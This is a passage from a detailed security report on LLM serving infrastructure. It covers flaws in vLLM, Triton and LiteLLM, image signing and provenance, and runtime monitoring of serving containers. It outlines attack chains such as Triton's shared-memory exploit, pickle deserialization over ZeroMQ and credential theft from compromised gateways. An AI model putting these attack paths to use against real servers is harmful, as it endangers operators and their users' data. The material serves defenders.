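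Any of these flaws would have let someone who could write to the model folder run code every time vLLM started. Replacing the container with one from a clean image of the same version would not have stopped this. The operator would have had to install a newer version of vLLM and replace the model's files with a fresh copy from a trusted source.

An attacker who copies a key from a container can use it until it expires or someone cancels it, even if the operator destroys the container. Sysdig found "risky" service accounts at 60% of enterprises. These are accounts for programs instead of people, with administrator-level access and keys that don't change regularly.

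What an attacker can do next depends on which key they have. A key with write access to the private registry would let them upload a tampered image after the operator has cleaned up. A key that can edit the cluster's configuration would let them turn on prompt logging. An ordinary user's access key would let them send requests at the company's expense, but not see anyone else's conversations.

Brief access can be enough to collect these keys, even without running code on the server. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in the Ollama engine, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, that could let a stranger read parts of the server's memory, possibly including API keys, environment variables and other users' conversations. The security company Cyera, which named the flaw Bleeding Llama, estimated that it affected more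 than 300,000 servers. Updating to version 0.17.1 closes the leak, but any keys someone had already read would still work.

### The Triton flaws of 2025

An attacker can also wait until a genuine image is running and then tamper with the server. In 2025 Wiz found three flaws in Triton that together could let an attacker take full control of a server over the network without logging in. Such an attack would not change the image's digest, so checking the digest would not reveal it.

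| Flaw | What it could allow by itself | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23320 | An oversized request reveals internal information | 7.5 (high) |
| CVE-2025-23334 | A request makes the server read outside the intended memory | 5.9 (medium) |
| CVE-2025-23319 | A request makes the server write outside the intended memory | 8.1 (high) |

The two higher scores come from *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) and *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), both from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The lowest comes from *CVE-2025-23334*, published by NKI, Hungary's national cyber centre.

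The attack began with the error message that revealed the name of the Python backend's shared memory. Triton lets clients pass data through their own shared memory to avoid sending large inputs over the network. The leaked name was useful because Triton didn't check whether the memory a client specified belonged to that client or to Triton.

The backend's memory holds the data in transit and the messages and structures that determine what the backend does next. Wiz found that corrupting those messages and structures could lead to control of the whole server, but withheld the details of how. That control would give an attacker much the same access as a tampered image.

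Severity scores are a poor guide to a chain of flaws like this. On its own, the first flaw only reveals information, and an operator who had hidden Triton's detailed error messages might have thought the problem was fixed. The flaw mattered mainly because it made the later steps possible.

Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged them the next day. NVIDIA published the fix on 4 August, 81 days after the report, in version 25.07 of both the server and the Python backend. Its bulletin listed fixes for more than a dozen flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. According to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover*, NVIDIA also told operators to follow its deployment guidance. That guidance limits the shared memory and logging features to authorised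 users.

Separately from Wiz, contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own found another flaw in how Triton handles its internal messages. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could have exploited it without logging in and, by combining it with other flaws, run code as root. The same contestants reported a related flaw in how Triton reads shared memory.

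Suppose an intruder used the Wiz chain against an unpatched server that restarts every night. The restart would remove the intruder's changes from memory, but the flaws would remain and the intruder could repeat the attack the next day. Installing version 25.07 would prevent this, because it closes the flaws and starts a new process. It would not repair the model's Python code if the intruder had edited it in a folder outside the image.

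### Similar flaws in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM

Serving engines often share code, so the same mistake can appear in several of them. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes one such mistake in how engines pass messages between their own processes and machines. The engines received data through ZeroMQ without checking the sender, and unpacked it with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Anyone who could reach the connection might have been able to run their own program on the server.

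Oligo first found the mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. In some cases, developers had copied whole files from another project. The affected file in SGLang opened with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers.

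The projects chose different remedies. TensorRT-LLM added a check that rejects messages from anyone without a shared secret, and Modular replaced pickle with msgpack. vLLM made its newer V1 engine the default, which left the flaw in place for anyone who kept using the older V0 engine. SGLang's fixes were incomplete when Oligo published its account. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives scores of 8.0 for the vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, and 8.8 for the TensorRT-LLM flaw, CVE-2025-23254. Oligo cites 9.3 for the TensorRT-LLM flaw, which NVIDIA fixed in version 0.18.2.

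The vLLM flaw makes recovery harder because it could let an intrusion spread from one machine to others. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30165* explains that the secondary machines in a deployment unpacked whatever the primary machine sent them, so an attacker who controlled the primary could take over the rest. If the operator restarted only a secondary, the primary could infect it again, and restarting only the primary would leave the attacker's code running on the secondaries. The operator would have to stop all the machines before restarting any of them.

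A related flaw affected vLLM when it ran with Mooncake, a system for moving cached results between machines. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) scores it at 9.8, partly because the vulnerable connections accepted traffic from every network the machine was on. vLLM 0.8.5 fixed it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, another flaw let anyone with ordinary API access crash servers running versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, and might have let them take over those servers.

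A vLLM flaw from 2026 resembles the Triton chain. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how an invalid image file produced an error message containing a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, and this leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. The leak could let the attacker run code when combined with a fault in the software that decodes images. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

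Triton needed repeated fixes in 2026 as well. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 19 May told users to move to version 26.03 or later to fix an authentication bypass. Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* lists six flaws fixed in that update, the most severe with a score of 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) records another authentication bypass in July, with a score of 6.5. By 9 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) had warned of new flaws in versions up to 26.03 and up to 26.06. An operator who had installed 26.03 in May, as NVIDIA advised, needed to update again less than four months later.

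Researchers found most of these flaws and vendors fixed them, so they don't show how often criminals exploit them. The evidence of real attacks is firmer for gateways. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed attacks on running LiteLLM gateways on 8 June. Anyone with a valid access key, however limited, could run commands on the gateway's machine, and a flaw in another component could remove the need for a key. LiteLLM fixed the problem in version 1.83.7. Operators who couldn't update were told to restrict network access and replace the stored credentials.

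### Does frequent redeployment solve the problem?

Some operators replace their containers every day or every few hours, whether or not anything is wrong. This limits how long an intruder who has changed only a running process can keep access. If intrusions begin at random times, that access lasts 12 hours on average when the server restarts every 24 hours, or 30 minutes when it restarts every hour. Without restarts, it could last for months.

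Servers are starting faster, so hourly restarts would take up less of their time. At 160 seconds each, restarts would take up 4.4% of a server's time. InstantInfer, the modified version of vLLM that Yuan and colleagues built, reduced startup time by a factor of up to 7.2 by doing more of the work in parallel. At that speed, the loss would be about 0.6%. *Foundry* (2026) cites a method of sending weights between machines that loads a trillion-parameter model in under two seconds.

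Some methods of starting servers faster create more files, which operators need to protect as carefully as the image. Foundry, for example, saves recorded GPU operations and their compiled code so that a new server can load them instead of producing them again. Restarting a server that recreates everything at start-up discards whatever an attacker did to the old process, but if the server loads saved code, an attacker's changes to that code can survive the restart.

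Frequent redeployment does not fix a tampered image, and with a moving tag it can make infection more likely. LiteLLM's malicious image was available on Docker Hub for 154 minutes. An operator who fetched "latest" at a random time each week would have had about a 1.5% chance of getting it, and one who did so each day about 11%. An operator who fetched it every hour would certainly have got it. The hourly operator would also have returned to a clean image soonest, but the malware would already have had time to take the gateway's credentials. Pinning an approved digest avoids this trade-off because the operator can restart often without downloading a new image.

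An attacker's access can also survive a restart through settings stored outside the container. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* describes a flaw in LiteLLM versions before 1.83.9 that let ordinary users change the gateway's configuration and potentially make it load malicious Python code from cloud storage. If the altered configuration was stored in the gateway's database, each new container would read it and load the same code. Check Point, the security company that found the flaw, advised operators to replace their AI provider keys if there was any sign that someone had gained access before the update.

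Redeployment therefore works best for a server that keeps almost nothing between runs. It starts from an approved digest, reads its weights from a folder it can't write to, and discards its compiled code when it stops. Its credentials expire within hours, and the operator installs security fixes promptly. An intruder would lose their changes at the next restart, their stolen credentials would expire soon afterwards, and they would need a new flaw to return.

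For a server that doesn't meet those conditions, the operator has to close the way in and replace the tampered code on every machine before issuing new keys, or the attacker's code could read those too. A restart also erases the memory of the running process, which may hold the only evidence of what the attacker changed, so an operator who suspects tampering should cut the server off from the network and save a copy of its memory before restarting it.

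## What does an image signature prove, and which tampering would it catch?

A valid image signature proves that someone with a particular key, or a particular automated job, signed one exact image. Checking the signature would catch most tampering after a release, such as an image swapped in a registry. It would not catch malicious code that was already in the image when the project signed it, as happened at LiteLLM in October 2026.

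### From one byte to a digest

Image signing depends on a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with that hash. A tiny change to the file produces an unrelated hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Each layer of an image is a file with its own hash. The image's configuration, which holds the entrypoint and default environment variables, is also a file with its own hash. A short text called the manifest lists all these hashes, and the hash of the manifest is the image's digest.

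Suppose an image has two layers, one containing only "abc" and the other only "hello". Someone changes one byte in the second layer, turning "hello" into "Hello".

| Part of the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the first layer | ba7816bf | ba7816bf |
| Hash of the second layer | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 |
| Digest (hash of the manifest) | 7c1e90d2 | e46b03fa |

The layer hashes are the real hashes of those words, cut to eight characters, and the digests are invented. If the attacker leaves the manifest unchanged, the second layer no longer matches the hash listed there, and the downloading machine rejects the layer. If the attacker updates the manifest, its digest changes, and a machine that requested the old digest rejects the manifest. The same steps work for layers of several gigabytes.

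A digest doesn't show who made an image. An operator who pinned the digest behind LiteLLM's "latest" tag at noon UTC on 21 October would have pinned the malware.

### Signing with a stored key

The tool cosign writes a short statement containing the image's digest and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The digest depends on every byte of the image, so the signature covers the whole image. An attacker can't reuse the signature for another image because that image would have a different digest.

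LiteLLM began signing its images after the March attack. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, by chief executive Dholakia, introduced one signing key for all images on GitHub's registry from version 1.83.0 onwards. The project also made version tags permanent, but at first only on Docker Hub. Users that spring might therefore have had to choose between a documented signature on GitHub's registry and a permanent tag on Docker Hub.

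Users also need to get the right public key. LiteLLM keeps it in a file in its source repository, and Dholakia gave two ways to fetch it. One uses the hash of the commit that added the key, so the file can't change. The other uses a release tag, which is easier to read but depends on GitHub's tag protection. Someone with an owner's access, as the October attacker had, could probably have turned off that protection and pointed the tag at a commit containing their own public key. Users who fetched the key by tag would then have accepted the attacker's signatures.

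The private key needs protection for as long as anyone trusts it. A thief who copies it can sign images on their own computer months later, without using the project's pipeline.

### Keyless signing

"Keyless" signing still uses a key, but only for a few minutes. In a GitHub workflow, it works like this:

1. GitHub gives the running job a token that identifies its repository, workflow file and branch.
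2. Cosign creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Sigstore, a free signing service for software.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the temporary key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. Cosign signs the image's digest and records the signature in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed.
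5. Cosign discards the private key.

A verifier can later use the log to confirm that the signature was made during the certificate's short validity period. The verifier must also check whose certificate it is, since anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid certificate for their own workflow.

LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends requiring the exact signing identity, which is the file release.yml on the main branch of the repository BerriAI/project-releaser, and warns against loose patterns. For example, a rule that accepted any repository with "litellm" in its name would also have accepted a workflow in the attacker's lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm.

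LiteLLM switched to keyless signing on 15 November 2026, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, and also uses it for new patch releases of older versions. It signs its Helm chart, a package of Kubernetes configuration for installing the gateway, the same way. The chart's signature protects LiteLLM's default settings, but not the settings each operator adds.

### Provenance and its levels

An image signature identifies the signer. Provenance adds a record of the image's source code and build process. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines three levels of assurance for provenance.

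| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the image or record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | A malicious build step that tries to forge the record |

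These levels rate the build process, not the source code. If a level 3 service builds malicious source code, the resulting software will be malicious even though the record of its origin is accurate.

The provenance record is useful only if someone compares it with what they expected. A check might require that the source was BerriAI/litellm, that the build ran in the project's usual workflow and that the code came from a release branch. Dholakia's announcement listed provenance as a future step, and LiteLLM's current guide explains how to check signatures but not provenance.

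### Checking images before they start

An operator can verify images by hand, but someone will eventually skip the check. Admission control automates the check by making the cluster refuse any image that fails a policy. LiteLLM recommends Sigstore's Policy Controller for Kubernetes. The operator writes a policy that specifies an image address pattern and a required signing identity, and the controller rejects any image that matches the pattern but lacks a valid signature from that identity.

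This protection can have gaps. The controller enforces the policy only in namespaces (sections of the cluster) that the operator has labelled for it. If a policy lists more than one key or identity, a signature from any one of them is enough. LiteLLM suggests listing its replacement key alongside the keyless identity during the changeover, then removing the key once every container runs a keyless release. If the operator forgets to remove it, the controller will keep accepting images signed by anyone who has the key.

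A signature policy applies only to images whose address matches its pattern. LiteLLM's example covers images from GitHub's registry, so it would not apply to the same gateway downloaded from Docker Hub. The controller would then treat that image according to the operator's setting for images that no policy covers.

Support also varies between cloud providers. According to LiteLLM, Google's Binary Authorization checks signatures against a public key, so it can't verify keyless signatures. AWS has no built-in check of cosign signatures when a container starts. The guide suggests running the check in the company's deployment pipeline instead, just before the image goes live. Anyone who can start containers outside that pipeline avoids the check.

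A pipeline that verifies a tag and then deploys the same tag is also vulnerable, because the tag could come to point to a different image between the two steps. It is safer to look up the digest once, verify it and deploy that digest.

Cosign normally stores a signature as a separate object next to the image, so moving an image to a private registry with a simple download and upload may leave the signature behind. The cluster would then reject a legitimate image, and the quickest fix for an engineer under pressure is to turn off the signature policy.

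### Four kinds of tampering

The table compares three precautions: running only images whose digests the operator approved before the tampering, requiring the publisher's signature, and requiring provenance that names the expected source.

| Tampering | Approved digest | Signature | Provenance source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image swapped in the registry | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Tag moved to the attacker's image | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
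| Poisoned dependency in the build | Stops it until the next upgrade | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hijacked release pipeline | Stops it until the next upgrade | Misses it | May stop it |

An attacker who breaks into a registry, or steals only its upload password, can replace an image but can't sign the replacement as the publisher unless they also control the publisher's key or workflow. The same is true of a company's private registry, as long as the company doesn't keep its signing key on the same server.

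If an attacker moves a tag to an image they made, the signature check rejects the image. But the attacker could instead point the tag at an old, genuine release with a known security flaw, then break in through that flaw. The old image would still have a valid signature, because an ordinary cosign signature covers the digest and doesn't tie it to a version number. An operator can avoid this by pinning digests or by comparing the version inside the image with the one they asked for.

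If someone had exploited the dependency confusion flaw in vLLM's Dockerfile during an official build, the build would have finished normally and any signing step would have signed the result. The provenance would have listed vLLM's real repository and the correct commit, because the attacker would have replaced only a downloaded package and left the source unchanged. A list of the image's components would have included flashinfer-jit-cache, as expected. To notice the substitution, someone would have needed the hash of the genuine package.

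**A hijacked pipeline.** Here the attacker doesn't need to steal the signing key, because the pipeline uses it for them.

### Would keyless signing have stopped the October release?

Attackers hijacked LiteLLM's own pipeline, which LiteLLM says "built, signed and published" the malicious version. IT-Administrator likewise describes the results as signed but manipulated. LiteLLM's recommended check would therefore probably have passed on the image from GitHub's registry.

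LiteLLM was still using a stored key at the time, but keyless signing probably would not have stopped the attack either. This is an inference from how the attack worked, and LiteLLM has not tested it. Jensen and Wang explain that the attacker first tried to get a change to the release repository through normal review. When the repository's strict approval rules blocked this, the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and pushed the change directly.

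The keyless identity consists of a repository, the path of a workflow file and a branch, and does not depend on the file's contents. If the altered workflow ran from its usual path on the main branch, Sigstore would have issued a certificate with the usual identity. An exact identity check would have failed only if the attacker had used another file, branch or repository, and someone who could already push to the main branch had no reason to do that.

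Keyless signing would still have left the attacker no long-lived signing key to steal and use later. To sign each new malicious image, the attacker would have had to run LiteLLM's workflow again, which the company could prevent by locking its accounts.

The release would also have left an entry in Rekor, a public log run by a third party. The attacker deleted the workflow's run records within minutes of publishing but could not have deleted that entry. LiteLLM could have set up an alert for every new signature under its identity and compared each one with its release schedule. Sigstore's certificates also record the commit of the workflow that ran, so an investigator could have traced the signature to the altered version.

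Jensen and Wang write that the company learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, well over an hour after it appeared on PyPI. It was not yet 6 a.m. in California, and removing the Docker images took longer because the team had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. An alert at 11:46 might have saved some time, although it would also have had to wake someone.

### What would a source check have added?

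A check of the source repository would have been more likely to catch the tampering. The October image's build records named the lookalike repository, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials* (2026). A policy that required the source repository to be exactly "BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected the image, despite its valid signature.

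It is unclear whether this record was signed provenance or just a label that the build added to the image. The attacker controlled the workflow, so if one of its steps wrote the record, they could have written the genuine name there instead. They evidently didn't, perhaps because they expected nobody to check. At SLSA level 3, the build service would have created the record where the workflow couldn't tamper with it.

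To catch the lookalike, the provenance also has to record which repository supplied the code, and the policy has to check that field. LiteLLM's release workflow lives in one repository and fetches the gateway's code from another. Provenance for a GitHub build commonly records the repository where the workflow ran, which here was LiteLLM's own, so a policy that checked only that repository would have accepted the October image.

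An attacker who expected such a check could have used the owner's token to put the malicious code into the real BerriAI/litellm repository, and the policy would then have accepted it. But this would have exposed the code in a public repository that thousands of people follow, which the October attacker never had to do.

Comparing the released files with the source can also reveal this kind of tampering. The three files that ran the malware appear only in the published package of version 1.107.0, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026). Comparing file names would have exposed them without anyone having to work out what the files did.

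That can be an advantage over scanning for malicious code. The same OSV entry includes an assessment from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security scanner, which reported no code in 1.107.0 that steals secrets or downloads other programs. The entry does not explain how the scanner reached this result. The scanner may not have examined the extra files, because they sat outside LiteLLM's own package folder.

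### Why the old key still counts for old images

After the attack, LiteLLM images fell into four groups.

| When LiteLLM published the image | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Before version 1.83.0 | There is no signature |
| From version 1.83.0 until the attack on 21 October 2026 | The old key |
| 24 October to 15 November 2026 | The replacement key |
| Since the switch on 15 November 2026 | The keyless identity |

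LiteLLM replaced its old signing key on 23 October, without needing proof that the attacker had copied it. Jensen and Wang say the company decided early on to assume the attacker had copied every token and key it owned. The pipeline had used the signing key to sign malware, and anyone with a copy could sign more.

A signature check confirms which key signed an image, but not who used the key. LiteLLM therefore tells users to trust its old key only on images published before version 1.107.0, because the attacker could have used it to sign a newer image. The older images have not changed since LiteLLM signed them, and rejecting the key entirely would have left operators with no way to verify them.

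The rule works only if the operator knows when an image appeared. The creation date inside an image is no help, because whoever builds the image can set it to anything. A digest the operator recorded before 21 October is good evidence, and so is a Rekor entry for the signature from before that date.

Signatures made from 10 to 21 October deserve more caution because the attacker could have had the signing key then. The attacker already had an owner's access to LiteLLM's repositories and was collecting secrets from its build system. LiteLLM says that all versions before 1.107.0 are safe, but for an image from that period, the assurance comes from the company's investigation rather than from the signature.

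The replacement public key appeared in the repository two days after someone had hijacked the project, so users had good reason to wonder whose it was. A week later, on 30 October, LiteLLM noted that GitHub now showed the change as verified, and added the key's fingerprint (a hash of the key file) to its incident post so that users could compare the file with a value published elsewhere. Keyless signing has no key file to replace, but users still have to learn the correct workflow identity from a source they trust.

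### Which serving engines have signed images?

The clearest documentation for a vLLM image comes from Chainguard, which rebuilds it. Chainguard says that its containers meet SLSA level 3 and that it produces provenance and a list of components for every release. If these claims about its own product are accurate, a customer can confirm that an image came from Chainguard's build system. These measures do not cover the official vllm/vllm-openai image on Docker Hub, and they would not expose malicious code that Chainguard had taken from vLLM's source.

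NVIDIA supplies a public key for checking signed images in NGC, the registry where it publishes Triton and TensorRT-LLM. Operators should still check that the exact image they use is signed, since older ones may not be. TGI's repository is read-only, so any unsigned images there will probably never be signed.

For the official vLLM and TGI images, it is safest to assume there is no usable signature until a check succeeds. Cosign can list the signatures and provenance attached to an image. Anyone can sign an image with their own key, so a signature is useful only if the project states which key or workflow it signs with.

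If the publisher has not signed an image, the operator can. After testing the image, the operator signs its digest with its own key and sets the cluster to accept only images with that signature. This protects against later swaps and moved tags, and it stops an employee from starting an unapproved image just by uploading it to the internal registry, but it does not prove that the publisher's build was clean. LiteLLM advises companies that build their own version of its gateway to sign it themselves, since LiteLLM's identity will not match.

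### How many operators check?

Very few people seem to have verified images with Docker Content Trust, which Docker introduced in 2015. When Docker announced the system's retirement in July 2025, it said that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from Docker Hub used it.

That number covers one ageing tool and leaves out cosign users, who are hard to count because the check can happen entirely on an operator's own machines. Large companies with strict rules may verify every image, while small teams may verify none.

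Docker Content Trust was off by default, and cosign verification is also opt-in. The standard command for starting vLLM downloads and runs the image without checking for a cosign signature. To check it, an operator must install a second tool and find the right signing identity, and the result is almost always the same as if they had skipped the check. Projects can sign every release and still leave most of their users unprotected, unless cluster software or cloud services start checking signatures by default.

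### What would independent rebuilding add?

Signatures and provenance both require trust in the machine that built the image. A reproducible build reduces the need for that trust. If the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes, several organisations can build the image separately and compare digests. If an attacker changed only one build machine, the digest of its image would differ from the others.

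In the Trivy attack, the attackers added their program during the build, so the source looked clean. A project that automatically compared each release with a separate build could have noticed the difference before publishing the release.

Rebuilding is less useful against a poisoned dependency. If every builder downloads the same malicious package, they produce the same malicious image, and the digests match. To catch this, the builders would also have to compile the packages from source or obtain them separately.

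Exact reproduction is difficult even for simple software. Build tools write the current time into files, list files in whatever order the disk returns them, and include the names of temporary folders. A difference in any of these changes the digest without affecting how the program runs. Developers can set a fixed time and sort the files, but they have to find every such difference.

Images for GPU servers add several problems of their own:

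- NVIDIA distributes many CUDA libraries only as finished programs, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them from source.
- The GPU compiler is also closed, and outsiders can't easily find or fix the parts that make its output vary.
- Compiling the GPU code takes hours on powerful machines, which makes independent checks expensive.
- Builds reuse compiled code from a shared cache to save time, and a rebuild that reads the same cache is not independent.
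- A project such as vLLM makes separate images for different hardware, and each one needs its own comparison.

vLLM has already done some of the necessary work by pinning every dependency to a fixed version. Without that step, two builds on different days could have included different packages and would never have matched. Fixed versions alone don't make the compiled files identical.

Comparing only part of the image is much easier, because much of the vLLM code that handles readable prompts is ordinary Python, which goes into the image as text files. An operator can compare those files with the official source for the same release, and the other Python packages with the copies their publishers distribute. Any extra file that Python runs at start-up should stand out. The compiled GPU code would remain unverified, but it works mainly on numbers, while the Python code has access to the text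 and can more easily send it elsewhere.

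## What would runtime monitoring see?

Runtime monitoring means watching a running container's processes, files, system calls and network connections for unexpected behaviour. It has a good chance of catching tampered serving code that sends prompts to a new address, starts another program or writes to the wrong files. It would probably miss code that edits a response inside the serving process and returns it to the user over the usual connection.

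### What a healthy serving container does

After a serving engine loads its weights, it accepts requests, runs them through the model and returns text until someone stops it. Nobody needs to log in to the container, and new programs rarely start in it.

The configuration determines how many processes a server runs. A four-GPU vLLM server that started with the usual six should still have six a month later, so a seventh needs an explanation.

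Requests usually come from one or two known callers, such as a gateway or a reverse proxy, and the engine replies on the connections those callers opened. An engine with its weights on disk rarely needs to open its own connections to the internet. It reads libraries and weights at start-up, and afterwards it mostly writes logs.

A serving container is much easier to monitor than a developer's laptop, because it is often enough to detect that an action is new. A laptop's owner installs packages, visits new websites and runs unfamiliar programs every day, so a monitor there has to determine whether each new action is harmful.

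*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable this kind of software is. The researchers recorded every system call made by PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow, three frameworks for running models. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something a program can't do alone, such as open a file, start another program or connect to a network. After running about 1,600 harmless models, the researchers listed the expected actions for each framework, with separate lists for loading a model and running it. The lists had between 4 and 21 entries.

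The lists could be so short partly because matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of a model's work, needs no system calls. vLLM runs on PyTorch, but it also handles web traffic and communicates with a GPU driver, so its list would be longer.

### Normal activity that can look suspicious

Serving engines do a few things that would worry a monitor if nobody had planned for them.

| Activity | When it happens | How to make it predictable |
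|---|---|---|
| Downloading a model | At start-up, if there is no stored copy | Download it beforehand in a separate job |
| Compiling GPU code | Mostly at start-up | Allow compilers only until the server is ready |
| Sending usage statistics | At start-up and every few minutes | Turn them off |
| Fetching images or audio | When a request contains a link | Allow only named websites |
| Talking to other GPU machines | All the time | Use an isolated network with a fixed list of machines |
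| Sending logs and traces | All the time | Use one internal collector |

Usage statistics, or telemetry, are the easiest outbound traffic to overlook. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* says that the engine reports anonymous data by default, such as the cloud provider, the type of GPU, the model's architecture and some settings. According to its source code, vLLM sends a report at start-up and another every 10 minutes. It also saves each report in a local file, so an operator can read what the server sent.

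TGI does the same when it runs in a Docker container. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes a message at start-up, one at shutdown and one every 15 minutes in between. TensorRT-LLM also has telemetry, which, according to NVIDIA's *Telemetry*, collects no free-form text unless a developer has specifically approved the field.

Engine telemetry should not contain prompts, but it gets operators used to a container that regularly contacts an outside server. According to Help Net Security, the October LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to a "healthcheck" address, a name that would look routine in a list of connections. Turning telemetry off, through an environment variable in vLLM or a start-up option in TGI, removes one innocent explanation for a regular outbound connection.

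Links in requests are a less obvious source of connections. Some models accept images and audio, which vLLM can download from an address in the user's message. Unless the operator limits which websites are allowed, a user can make an untampered server connect to an unknown outside machine or to a private service inside the company. The vLLM project recommends setting that limit and also refusing redirects, because an approved website could redirect the server to one that isn't approved.

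An unfamiliar open port may also have nothing to do with tampering. PyTorch's communication system can listen on all of a machine's network interfaces, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. The operator should still block outside access to that port.

### Watching system calls

Most tools for monitoring containers use eBPF, which *ProfInfer* (2026) describes as a way to run small, restricted programs inside the kernel without modifying it. These programs can react to system calls as they happen. The monitoring tool runs on the host, outside the container, so tampered code in an ordinary container can't simply turn it off, but someone who controls the host could.

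Falco and Tetragon are widely used open-source runtime monitoring tools. *FedMon* (2025) classifies Falco as a tool that only reports events and Tetragon as one that can also block them. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that Falco raises an alert after the kernel has carried out a system call. If the call opened a connection to an attacker's server, some data may already have left by the time anyone reads the alert.

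A monitoring tool that can block an action may be configured only to log it. One of Tetragon's published example policies watches for kernel modules, which are code that extends the kernel and can hide an intruder. The policy logs each attempt to load a module but doesn't block it.

Four rules would cover much of what matters on a serving container:

- no new program starts after the server is ready, especially a shell or a compiler;
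- no process writes to the folders that hold Python packages;
- no process connects to an address outside the approved list;
- no process opens credential files that the engine doesn't use.

The October malware would probably have broken the last two by collecting credentials and sending them out. Its hourly check of GitHub would have been a second unexpected connection, but some organisations allow GitHub everywhere and would have missed it.

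### Comparing and locking files

Docker stores changes to a container's files in a separate layer on top of the image. To compare a running container with its image, an operator only has to list that layer's contents. For vLLM, the layer might include some compiled code, temporary files and the local copy of its usage reports. A changed vLLM source file, or a new file that Python runs at start-up, would be easy to spot.

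The comparison leaves out folders mounted from outside, such as the model folder, so those need their own list of approved hashes. It also does not detect changes that exist only in memory.

The cluster can start the container with a read-only file system, which prevents most such changes instead of detecting them later. The engine still needs somewhere to write temporary files and compiled code. vLLM lets the operator move most of its caches with a single setting, so they can go in an empty folder that the cluster deletes when the container stops. Judging by its source code, vLLM writes each usage report to disk before sending it, so making its home folder read-only would probably stop the telemetry too.

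Neither measure would have flagged the files that ran the October malware. Those files were part of the image, so the running container matched it exactly.

### Restricting outbound connections

In Kubernetes, a network policy can block every connection a container tries to open except those to listed destinations. A text-only engine on one machine may need to reach only an internal log collector and DNS. vLLM's firewall advice mainly covers incoming connections, which doesn't stop tampered code inside the container from sending data out. The operator has to restrict outbound traffic separately and should get an alert for every blocked attempt.

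A network policy works only if the cluster's networking software enforces it, and it may not apply to containers that share the host's network. Large GPU clusters sometimes run containers this way for speed. Some of these clusters also use RDMA, which copies data directly from one machine's memory to another's. The kernel helps set up an RDMA link but doesn't handle each message, so a system-call sensor can't follow the traffic. RDMA links should run only on a network with no route to the internet.

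### Memory, environment variables and the registry

Zhang and colleagues match each type of attack on a language-model application to the traces it should leave. In one category, attackers change a model or its environment after deployment. Their example is an intruder with full rights in a container who edits the system prompt in the server's memory.

| What the attacker does | Trace to look for |
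|---|---|
| Changes the running server's memory | Another process uses ptrace or attaches to the server's memory |
| Changes model files on the server | Privileged logins and unauthorised writes |
| Redirects the server to another library or model | Changed variables such as LD_PRELOAD or MODEL_PATH |
| Replaces a model in the internal registry | An upload or moved tag from an account other than the approved build account |
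| Supplies a malicious model update | An unknown submitter, an invalid signature or unusual changes in the weights |

Debuggers use the ptrace system call to inspect and change another program. Engineers sometimes need it to investigate a crash or a slow server, but it should be rare enough in production for someone to check every use. Some monitors, including the one Digregorio and colleagues built, use ptrace themselves and would set off an alert on ptrace use.

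The alert covers only interference from another process. In the Triton attack that Wiz described, the server itself would have written to the shared memory while handling the attacker's requests. No debugger would have been involved, though a system-call sensor might have caught the intruder's next step, such as starting a shell.

The environment variable LD_PRELOAD tells Linux to load a chosen library before the others, so that its functions can replace theirs. A program normally reads its environment variables once, when it starts, so the best time to compare them with the approved configuration is at every start. For vLLM, the check should include the list of allowed plugins and the development mode setting, which adds an endpoint that lets callers run arbitrary functions in the engine. Other processes under the same user account may be able to read the server's variables, including any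 passwords in them, so an alert on such access is also useful.

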